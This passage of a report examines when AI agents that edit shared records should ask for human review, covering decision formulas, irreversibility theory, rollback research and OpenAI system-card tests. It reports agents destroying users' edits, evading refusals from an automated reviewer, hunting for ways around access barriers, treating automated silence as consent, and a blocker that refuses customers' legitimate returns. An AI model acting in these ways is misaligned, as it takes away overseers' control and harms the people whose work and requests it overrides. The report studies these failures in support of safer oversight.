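Hiding the entries saves more than reviewing them does, but only while the company can still recover them. Suppose it permanently deletes hidden entries after 30 days, and by then people have complained about 18 of the 20 entries hidden by mistake and got them restored. That leaves two real suppliers among the 982 entries still hidden. Reviewing those entries just before deletion is still worth about $9 each, more than twice what the review costs. The company could also keep the hidden entries indefinitely,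 since storing them costs almost nothing.

The rule assumes that the agent would otherwise go ahead, but sometimes the agent should neither go ahead nor ask for review. If removing a duplicate is worth only $10 instead of $150, permanent deletion loses money even with review. The average gain is $9.80, while the remaining mistakes cost an average of $10 and the reviewer costs $4. Hiding the entry without review brings the same average gain, with an average loss of $1.

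Someone has to estimate these numbers. If a manager has 100 entries checked thoroughly and finds two mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24% to 7%. Review would then become worthwhile at a loss somewhere from about $1,850 down to $63. Across that whole range, the agent should still request review for the permanent deletions on this list, at $5,000, and skip it for hidden entries, at $50. It is harder to estimate q, because it depends on how carefully people read what they approve. If the manager approves every request unread, q is 0 and review has no benefit. Reviewers also reject some correct edits, and c should include the benefit lost that way.

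### One faulty rule, 1,000 errors

The calculation so far treats each entry as a separate risk, but an agent usually applies one matching rule to the whole list, so its mistakes tend to have a common cause. For 1,000 deletions, an error rate of 2% could mean 20 scattered mistakes or a 2% chance that the matching program compared the wrong column and every deletion is wrong.

With permanent deletion, the average loss is $100,000 in both cases. The company can expect to lose about that much if the mistakes are scattered, but if they share a cause, it has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $5 million. A company that can cope with losing 20 suppliers may not survive losing all of them, so $5,000 per supplier is probably too low when the mistakes share a cause. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) treats catastrophe as a reason for precaution separate from irreversibility,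 partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses.

Checking is also much more useful when the mistakes have a common cause. If the rule is wrong about every entry, a $4 check of one entry tests all 1,000 deletions. If the same reviewer does the check and the agent stops when the reviewer finds a mistake, that one check prevents an average loss of $90,000.

Faulty rules are often wrong about only some entries. If the rule is wrong about a share s of the list, the chance that a random sample of n entries reveals no mistake is about

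(1 − q × s)ⁿ

If the rule is wrong about a fifth of the list, a sample of 20 misses the problem about 2% of the time. If it is wrong about one entry in 50, the same sample misses it about 70% of the time. A small sample is therefore good for finding a badly faulty rule, but it will often miss scattered mistakes. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent. If two branches of a firm look like duplicates to both the clerk and the program, a larger sample will not help much, and the clerk needs different information, such as the branches' bank accounts.

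Small batches limit the damage when a check comes too late or finds nothing. If the agent permanently deletes ten entries and someone examines the result before it continues, a completely faulty rule costs $50,000 before the examiner catches it, instead of $5 million. A pause between batches helps only if mistakes can come to light during it. If the suppliers all send invoices at the end of each quarter, an agent that starts just afterwards and deletes ten entries a day will have deleted about 900 before the first complaint.

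Epstein analyzes a similar trade-off for a producer who can order machines cheaply now or at a higher price later. The more the producer expects to learn in between, the smaller the first order should be. Splitting the supplier job into batches likewise has a drawback, because it takes extra runs and checks, but the information the agent expects to gain justifies them.

### When leaving an entry alone does the harm

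Leaving a record as it is until somebody knows more can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. A forest can be frozen by not cutting it down, but the supplier database keeps feeding the payment system even if nobody edits it. If a fraudster has replaced a supplier's bank account details, leaving the entry alone may let a payment go out that the company never recovers.

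Sunstein's 2008 essay discusses the same difficulty for climate change. Richard Posner, an American judge, argued for early cuts in emissions as a way of buying an option, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. Others argued for investing less in emissions cuts, because money spent on new equipment cannot be recovered. Shifting from fossil fuels to nuclear power may also bring irreversible risks. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility," Sunstein writes, and the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

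The review rule can account for this through d, the cost of delay. Suppose a duplicate entry has an outdated bank account, and each day it stays in use costs the company $20 on average. Review of a permanent deletion is worth $90 and costs $4, so asking is better than deleting at once only if the answer comes within about four days.

The agent may also have a reversible option between permanent deletion and waiting. It can hide the outdated entry at once and ask the manager afterwards. With the suspected fraud, it can block payments to the account while someone telephones the supplier. If the suspicion is wrong, the supplier gets its money a day late. The agent should likewise hide a public wiki page that contains a password, because an administrator can restore the page later but can't undo the exposure to people who have already read it.

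Such a step is not always available. A pharmacy's system may have to either show or hide a doubtful allergy warning, and a patient could be harmed either way. The agent then has to compare the two risks. A preference for reversible edits does not help it choose, because restoring the warning later would not undo the patient's injury.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Another objection is that nearly everything is irreversible in some respect. Sunstein notes that if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone, and that a highway the government later removes will still have occupied the land in the meantime. By this standard, hiding a supplier's entry for an hour is irreversible, and so is using an hour of the manager's time to review it. A rule against all irreversible actions would forbid every action, including waiting.

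Sunstein responds that people who worry about irreversibility usually mean something narrower. They may mean that restoring the earlier state would be extremely expensive or impossible, which is a matter of degree. The loss must also be serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it. American courts similarly require harm to be both serious and irreparable before they issue a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting while a case continues.

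The review rule fits this answer because it has no separate category for irreversible edits. Irreversibility matters because it usually increases L. But permanently deleting an exact duplicate entry that nothing refers to may do less harm than hiding the only entry for an important supplier.

Sunstein's other interpretation of irreversibility is harder to fit into the formula, because it concerns the loss of something unique, whose value money does not measure in the same way. His main example is an endangered species. Among shared records, the only copy of a village's recorded oral histories might qualify. Sunstein thinks this idea calls for a certain way of thinking about a loss but does not by itself settle which policy to adopt. The archivist can still use the rule to calculate how bad a loss must be for review to be worthwhile. With the supplier example's figures for p, q, c and d, the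 threshold is $222, and the archivist can judge whether losing the recordings would be worse than losing that amount without putting a price on them.

### When better information favors acting sooner

Epstein also challenges the general claim that expected information favors caution. The claim is correct for an all-or-nothing choice, because information is useful only to someone who still has a choice. The prospect of more information can therefore turn a decision to act irreversibly into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. The claim also holds for the planner who can pave any amount of farmland.

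Expecting to learn more does not always favor the flexible choice. When a person divides wealth between spending now and saving, saving is the flexible choice because money spent is gone. Someone who expects to learn more about future returns therefore has a reason to save more. But better information also means they can expect to do better in the future on average, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the result depends on how strongly the person dislikes risks to a given share of their wealth. On the usual scale for that dislike, people below 1 save more, people above 1 save less, and at exactly 1 the information makes no difference.

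Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar limit for a product that may do damage in the future. The prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if the consumer's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here is roughly the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain. Gollier and his colleagues call such conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

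Other economists have defended the original claim. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) reports that it holds more widely than people generally recognize, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the claim holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

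Permanently deleting a single supplier is an all-or-nothing choice, so these exceptions do not undermine the case for caution there. A company that adds up the dollars it loses to wrong deletions also has little reason to behave like Epstein's saver. But the result for all-or-nothing choices is only that better information makes waiting more attractive. Waiting may still do more harm than good, as in Traeger's example.

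Another of Epstein's models, in which a firm buys machines early and hires workers after learning more about the price of its product, is more relevant to databases. Depending on how the firm's profits respond to machines and prices, the prospect of better information can lead it to buy more machines, even though it cannot return them. Better information later might also favor an irreversible change to a database if the change makes that information easier to use. Suppose the agent could permanently move all the supplier records to a new system that keeps every earlier version of an entry. The more mistakes people are likely to report later, the more useful those saved versions would be, and the stronger the case for moving the records before the agent starts on the duplicates.

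## Experiments on undoing what agents do

A manager who lets an agent hide suppliers without review is assuming that the undo will work and take little effort. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this assumption. Some built agents that undo their own failed steps, and others tried to predict, before the agent acts, whether an undo will work. Much of this work builds on a database technique from the 1980s.

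### Sagas

A database can cancel an uncommitted transaction, but a long transaction holds resources while it stays open, and shorter transactions that need them have to wait. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, which they called a saga. Each smaller transaction commits on its own, so other users' transactions can run in between, and each has a compensating transaction that can offset its effects. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions offset the part that ran.

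If steps T₁ to T₃ succeed and T₄ fails, the system compensates in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

To merge two supplier entries, an agent could move the duplicate's open invoices to the surviving entry, switch payments to that entry's bank account, and then hide the duplicate. If it fails to hide the duplicate, it switches the account back and then moves the invoices back. But other users can see each step as soon as it commits. If the payment run starts while the merge is half finished, money may go to the wrong branch, and switching the account back will not retrieve it.

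*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. Its worked example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train. Each booking has a matching cancellation, which may carry a fee. The system stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and the links between bookings outside the model, because a model may lose track of them during a long task.

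Chang and Geng's experiments tested planning and involved no real bookings. In March 2025, they gave four models scheduling problems that changed partway through. In one, friends must collect passengers from Boston airport and run errands before a wedding, and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 planned for Pat to leave for the airport after 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. A log of completed actions would guard against this mistake. Chang and Geng state that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also produced a workable schedule, which they criticize as imprecise. They compare individual cases and give no success rates, so the paper is better evidence for keeping a log than for how reliably agents compensate for completed actions.

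### Undoing failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure success rates. Their system repairs failures in cloud services, using separate agents to detect a failure, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo the repair if it makes things worse. To judge that, the system computes

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity

where the weights w₁ to w₃ are positive numbers. The repair agent records the current state and then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. For example, a repair that takes severity from 12 up to 18 and then down to 9 stays in place. If severity goes from 15 to 30, the undo agent brings it back to 15.

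This only works if the undo agent can reverse every command. STRATUS therefore blocks commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, the tool moves it to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 repair problems in emulated cloud services, using the model GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
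|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undoing hardly helped, because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. Undo therefore made the agents more capable as well as safer. The benefit is probably smaller for current models, which should need fewer attempts than GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On a second set of 18 problems, the system solved half. In eight problems, it relied on restarting components, which cleared the artificial faults but usually wouldn't fix real hardware defects or configuration errors.

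The system guarantees that severity never ends up above its starting level, but severity can rise during a repair. Chen and colleagues leave these intermediate values out of the guarantee because the other agents don't see them, although customers of the service would feel the effects. The limit of 20 commands restricts only how long this harm lasts. The severity score would also miss many errors in a shared record. For example, deleting a real supplier sets off no alert, so the system would keep the deletion.

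STRATUS also lets only one agent change the system at a time, whereas people keep editing a wiki or company database while an agent works. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, lists rollback among several ways to make agents more reliable. It finds that the evidence for these methods comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### The agent's memory and the outside world

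After an undo, the agent's memory may no longer match the record. If an agent remembers merging two suppliers and someone then restores the database to its state before the merge, the agent will be wrong about what the database contains. If the agent's memory is restored too, the agent may repeat the mistake that made the undo necessary.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of the environment and the agent's working context before every action. When a reviewing model decides that an attempt is failing, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure and restores it. Lessons from the failed attempt stay in a separate memory, which excludes anything about the agent's current position. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on benchmarks where it could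 restore the environment.

Outside such benchmarks, restoring an agent to an earlier state often doesn't undo its effects on the world. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which the agent can only partly undo. Suppose an agent emails 50 suppliers to confirm their bank details, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before it sent the emails. It has no memory of the emails, so it may send them again. If it had made payments instead, the company might pay everyone twice. As a safeguard, Waghmare and Sufi describe a system called ACRFence, which keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what a restored agent may retry.

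Few systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents' memory and state and found some form of rollback in 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 cover systems that can revert a stored fact but not a payment. Common benchmarks give developers little reason to add rollback, because they count a payment as correct if it completes the task, even if the agent relied on outdated information and nobody could trace the payment back to it.

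### Classes of reversibility

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, according to what happens if the user changes the instructions halfway through a task:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result.
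- Irreversible actions, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, have no affordable remedy.

If a compensable action conflicts with the new instructions, the agent has to do extra work to compensate for it. If an irreversible action conflicts with them, the agent can no longer follow them fully. The paper concludes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Developers can loosen that bound by adding cancellation commands, making actions reversible by default, and scheduling irreversible steps last.

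The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. The ratio is only a rough guide because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for permanent deletion scores 0.9 no matter how many entries it deletes.

Under the proposed method, an agent that receives new instructions finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. It keeps everything before that point, undoes or compensates for what came after, and continues from there. Zhai and colleagues compared this with other responses in 1,008 runs with simulated tools, in which an agent planned an event, arranged travel or published a report. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5. The method scored 3.07 and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17,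 a difference that could be due to chance, but discarded 11.41 steps per run.

Carrying on without undoing anything scored 2.78. It matched the proposed method when the user added a requirement, but did much worse when the user imposed a restriction, scoring 1.92 against the method's 2.72.

The method suits a chain of steps that depend on one another. It would be wasteful for the supplier list, where most entries are independent. If the agent had made 1,000 compensable merges and the third one conflicted with the manager's new instructions, it would undo that merge and all 997 after it.

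Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and suggest how much autonomy an agent should have in each. The last column applies them to the supplier database.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act | Looking up a tax number |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone | Hiding an entry that the agent can unhide before anyone relies on the change |
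| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Placing an order that the agent can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Deleting an entry that only an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Deleting the only copy, or emailing bank details to a stranger |

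R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords and the availability of a service. A person can still explicitly authorize an R4 action. If an action has several effects, the most serious class applies. The system treats unknown tools as R4.

An action is R1 only if the earlier state is on record in full, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. An operator can move an action to R1 by having the system save a copy of the earlier state first, but the system must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. If the system can't confirm this, the action keeps its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of an action that discloses information, because the recipients would still know it.

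The classes don't measure how much harm an action does, and Waghmare and Sufi say reversibility should not replace an assessment of severity. An agent that followed only the suggested autonomy levels would ask before permanently deleting an exact duplicate, but might hide the record of the only supplier of a vital part without asking.

### Testing the undo commands

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether undo commands work as expected on files, Git and SQLite. In the file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later work. As a simpler safeguard than the three-way merge, they also tried restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. This never destroyed later work, but whenever a colleague had edited the file, it left the agent's mistake for someone to fix.

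The Git results show that an undo can easily remove the wrong change. The researchers had an agent make a commit and a colleague make another on top of it. The usual command for cancelling the agent's commit moves the branch back by one commit, so in both test cases it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work survived because the file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest would have prevented the error.

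Git undo steps also failed to restore everything. If the agent committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the branch and the files but not the markers Git uses to recognize an unfinished merge. Without them, Git would record the next commit as an ordinary one and lose the link to the other branch. In another test, a developer had selected a version of a file for the next commit and then kept editing the file. After the agent cleared the selection, adding the file again selected the newer version instead.

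In SQLite, the safest procedure was a conditional update. The researchers saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, then wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the row and preserved later changes to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the update did nothing. An agent could use this procedure to undo its change to a supplier's bank account number without overwriting a number that a clerk had entered since.

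Whether even a simple action can be undone can depend on the program. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, but the results show that a fixed label such as "restorable" can be right for a command under some conditions and wrong under others.

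### Who assigns the class

Somebody has to classify each tool before an agent can use these rules. Hints from the tool's provider can help. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, lets providers state whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Under the standard, developers should not rely on hints from sources they don't trust.

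Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers (the programs that offer tools to models under the protocol) and compared their own labels with the classes that the hints implied. The two differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, with the hints implying a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the hints cannot express compensation. But ten tools labelled irreversible in the registry had hints implying that they changed nothing. If an agent asked for approval before using any tool of class R2 or higher, relying on the hints would have led it to skip approval for 20 tools that needed it under the registry's labels and to ask unnecessarily for another 41.

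These figures measure disagreement between the hints and the registry, and the registry may be wrong as often as the hints. Its labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. Sufi, one of the two researchers, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this was not an independent check.

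The disagreement was greatest for R1, the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools that the registry labeled R1, kept one there, and moved the other 30 to a higher class, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. For instance, if a wiki edit counts as seen the moment it appears, an agent could hardly ever edit a page without asking.

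### Approval requests did not fall

One hope for such classes is that people will have to approve fewer actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by checking when different policies would have made the agent stop and ask for approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent did tasks such as handling airline bookings and customer orders. In the other 949, attackers had planted instructions in material the agent read. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

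The policy combined the classes with a guard against leaks. After the agent has read any data, the guard assigns R4 to any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Policy | Requests in ordinary runs | Attack actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Classes with the guard | 1,904 | 29 |
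| Classes with the guard, but web visits count as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The classes produced nine more requests than asking before every change. They caught 11 more attack actions, but only because the guard treated visiting a web page as a possible leak. Without that rule, the results were almost the same as asking before every change.

The likely reason is that few actions qualified as R1. Only 31 of the registry's 203 tools that make changes are in that class, so an agent would still have to ask about most kinds of change. In the replay, saving copies first removed only one request from the ordinary runs. An agent that mostly hides supplier entries might do better, since a large share of its edits could be restorable.

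A replay also can't show what would have happened after a request. The agent might have tried another approach if someone had refused, or a tired reviewer might have approved the attack. Waghmare and Sufi draw no conclusion about whether their policy reduces harm.

### Blocking actions that have no undo

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and block an action unless their system can find a way to undo it. Some earlier methods learn reversibility from experience, but POLAR relies on descriptions that a person writes by hand. Each description connects a tool to its effects through one of five relations, which determine a score between 0 and 1:

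| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here, w is the author's confidence in the description. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, checking the conditions against the current data. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

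Suppose undoing an agent's work means unhiding a supplier, which scores 1, and cancelling an order. If w is 0.95 and the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the cancellation and the whole sequence both score 0.855, so POLAR allows the work. With a loss of 0.2, the sequence scores 0.76 and POLAR blocks the work. If the work also included emailing an outsider, the sequence would score 0, however easy the rest was to undo. POLAR doesn't run the undo sequence to check that it works, so an error in a description can let a harmful action through.

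Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two stronger ones. The reward for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model on these tasks, fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and the model also did worse in the other two domains. The six models were small or mid-sized, so POLAR's effect on the most capable current models is unknown.

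The reward measures how well the agent completed its task, so a higher reward doesn't show that POLAR prevented harm. Nobody checked whether the 1,745 actions POLAR blocked were harmful or whether the customer had authorized them. In the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because the descriptions of those actions listed outside effects. Many customers were presumably entitled to return their purchases, and blocking their requests may explain why GPT-OSS-120B's reward in the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

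The gains may not come from assessing reversibility. In a test on airline tasks with Qwen3-8B, one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues allowed only actions with an exact inverse. Their airline descriptions contained no such actions, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Each version had its own comparison runs and the margins of error overlap, but the full system showed no advantage over blocking almost every change. Perhaps the weaker models often changed bookings they should have left alone, so almost any restriction helped.

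For a shared record, asking would usually make more sense than refusing, since the manager may have a good reason for an irreversible deletion. Kang and colleagues built a version of POLAR that asks the user for consent, but they withheld its results because their records of the experiment were inconsistent.

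## Tests of how often AI models destroy data or other people's work

The rule for prior review requires an estimate of p, the chance that an edit is wrong. A sample of the supplier list can show how many entries are not really duplicates, but not how often an agent will delete or overwrite something nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI tests its models for this behavior and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models.

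### Leaving a user's edits alone

The tests began with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple requests that can lead an agent to run destructive commands, such as a hard reset or a forced push. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. For example, a developer might correct a line in a file that an agent is rewriting. If the agent finds the unfamiliar line and resets the file to a version it recognizes, it erases the developer's correction.

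OpenAI responded by training the agent on such conflicts. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's, and the agent received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, respectively. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex for the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

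The test resembles the training. The agent has to complete a task in a workspace where the testers have planted a user's changes and data, and the avoidance score measures how well the agent preserves them. The scores for later models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, *GPT-5.5 System Card* and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (all 2026). GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

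| Model | Reported | Avoidance score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 |
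| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 |

The largest improvement came with GPT-5.3-Codex. Training with a simulated user probably doesn't explain all of it, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2-Codex the same way. Added instructions to be cautious may also have helped. OpenAI reports that it tested and deployed earlier models with such instructions and trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. Sol's lower score may therefore reflect the missing instructions as much as any change in the model. A company that writes its own instructions for an agent could restore the cautious ones.

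Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.90 in April and 0.88 in July, and it warns that earlier models' scores can shift because it reruns the tests on more recent versions of those models. The GPT-5.6 card doesn't give the number of tasks or the margin of error for this test.

### When the task must also succeed

An agent that stopped at the first sign of a conflict would never overwrite anything, so it could get a perfect avoidance score without doing any work. An impact penalty has the same weakness when λ is so high that the agent does nothing. The GPT-5.6 card therefore adds a stricter measure, which requires the agent to complete the task correctly without overwriting the user's data. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score 0.44. If both scores are shares of the same runs, subtracting one from the other gives this breakdown:

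| Model | Task correct, user's work intact | Task failed, user's work intact | User's work overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

In about half of the runs where the agent left the user's work intact, it did not complete the task, so a high avoidance score does not show that the agent can work around other people's edits. The last column may include runs in which the agent finished the task, perhaps by overwriting an edit that was in its way.

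The combined measure also has a limitation, because GPT-5.5 and Sol score the same on it even though Sol overwrote the user's work more often. If a harmless failure costs a developer $10 for another attempt and lost work costs $200 to redo, failures over a hundred runs would cost $2,840 with GPT-5.5 and $3,790 with Sol. If the developer could recover all the overwritten work for $10 each time, both models would cost $560. The choice between them therefore depends on whether overwritten work is recoverable, but neither score distinguishes work that survives in a commit from work that is permanently lost.

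### Undoing only the agent's own changes

In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file could erase a colleague's later edits. OpenAI has a test of whether agents avoid this mistake. After a long run in a workspace that also contains a simulated user's work, the agent has to revert its own changes and leave the user's in place. OpenAI gives two scores for each model:

| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
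|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the avoidance test but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work on this test. It had apparently learned to leave a user's edits alone during a task, but not to tell them from its own when cleaning up afterwards. OpenAI then trained its agents on this problem, and the scores rose.

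Even so, GPT-5.5 was far from reliable at it. OpenAI chose long and challenging runs, so agents should do better on ordinary ones. But these agents often could not put things back cleanly, and the usual argument for letting an agent make reversible edits assumes that it can. Undoing a change to a shared record is safer when the agent works from saved versions and a log of its actions than from its memory of what it changed.

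### Asking before acting

OpenAI also trains its models to ask for confirmation when they operate a computer on a user's behalf. Before GPT-5.4, it trained one fixed confirmation policy into the model. Starting with GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI, the model follows a policy written into its instructions, which OpenAI can update quickly and developers can adapt to their own products. A company could, for example, require confirmation before its agent permanently deletes a supplier's record but not before it hides one.

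The tests cover three kinds of confirmation:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

None of these categories is specifically about deletion. The general score, which is the lowest, is probably the closest guide. Suppose it means that Sol asks 93% of the time when it should, and that this holds for the supplier list too. Sol would then ask the reviewer about roughly 19 of the 20 real suppliers on the list, and the reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten. The company would lose 3.3 suppliers on average instead of 2, raising its loss from $10,000 to about $16,300.

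An agent that asked about everything would avoid that loss but waste the reviewer's time. OpenAI also treats unnecessary questions as a fault, and the GPT-5.6 card describes a test for agents that avoid work by asking permission when the task is already clear.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a test that shows how much a written policy can achieve. The agents worked in realistic applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. The testers made the instructions ambiguous and gave the agents similar-looking resources to confuse, but every task had a safe way to complete it. The table shows how often selected kinds of unwanted outcome occurred, without and with a confirmation policy:

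| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

In this test, the policy eliminated destructive actions by Sol, Terra and Luna. That is encouraging for anyone who runs an agent on a shared record, because writing a policy takes much less work than retraining a model. The policy did not help with service disruption, perhaps because the agents didn't predict that an action would interrupt a service and so didn't ask first. Even if an agent took no destructive action in 500 tasks, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

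### When the answer is no

Asking permission protects a record only if the agent accepts a refusal. Codex's Auto-review feature uses a second model to check certain commands and block those it considers unsafe. OpenAI tested what agents do immediately after such a refusal. Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited a gap in how the testers had set up the reviewer. Astra made no such attempts.

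The agents complied less often when the obstacle came from their surroundings, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Still, a manager who relies on a warning message to keep an agent away from part of a database should also restrict the agent's permissions.

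An agent may also go ahead when nobody answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting, where some of the actions it considered were outside the permitted scope. Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, it proceeded after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognized them as automated. These were unusual tasks, and Astra may have suspected a simulation. Even so, a system that manages shared records should hold a deletion until a person approves it, because an agent may take silence for consent.

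### Simulating deployment

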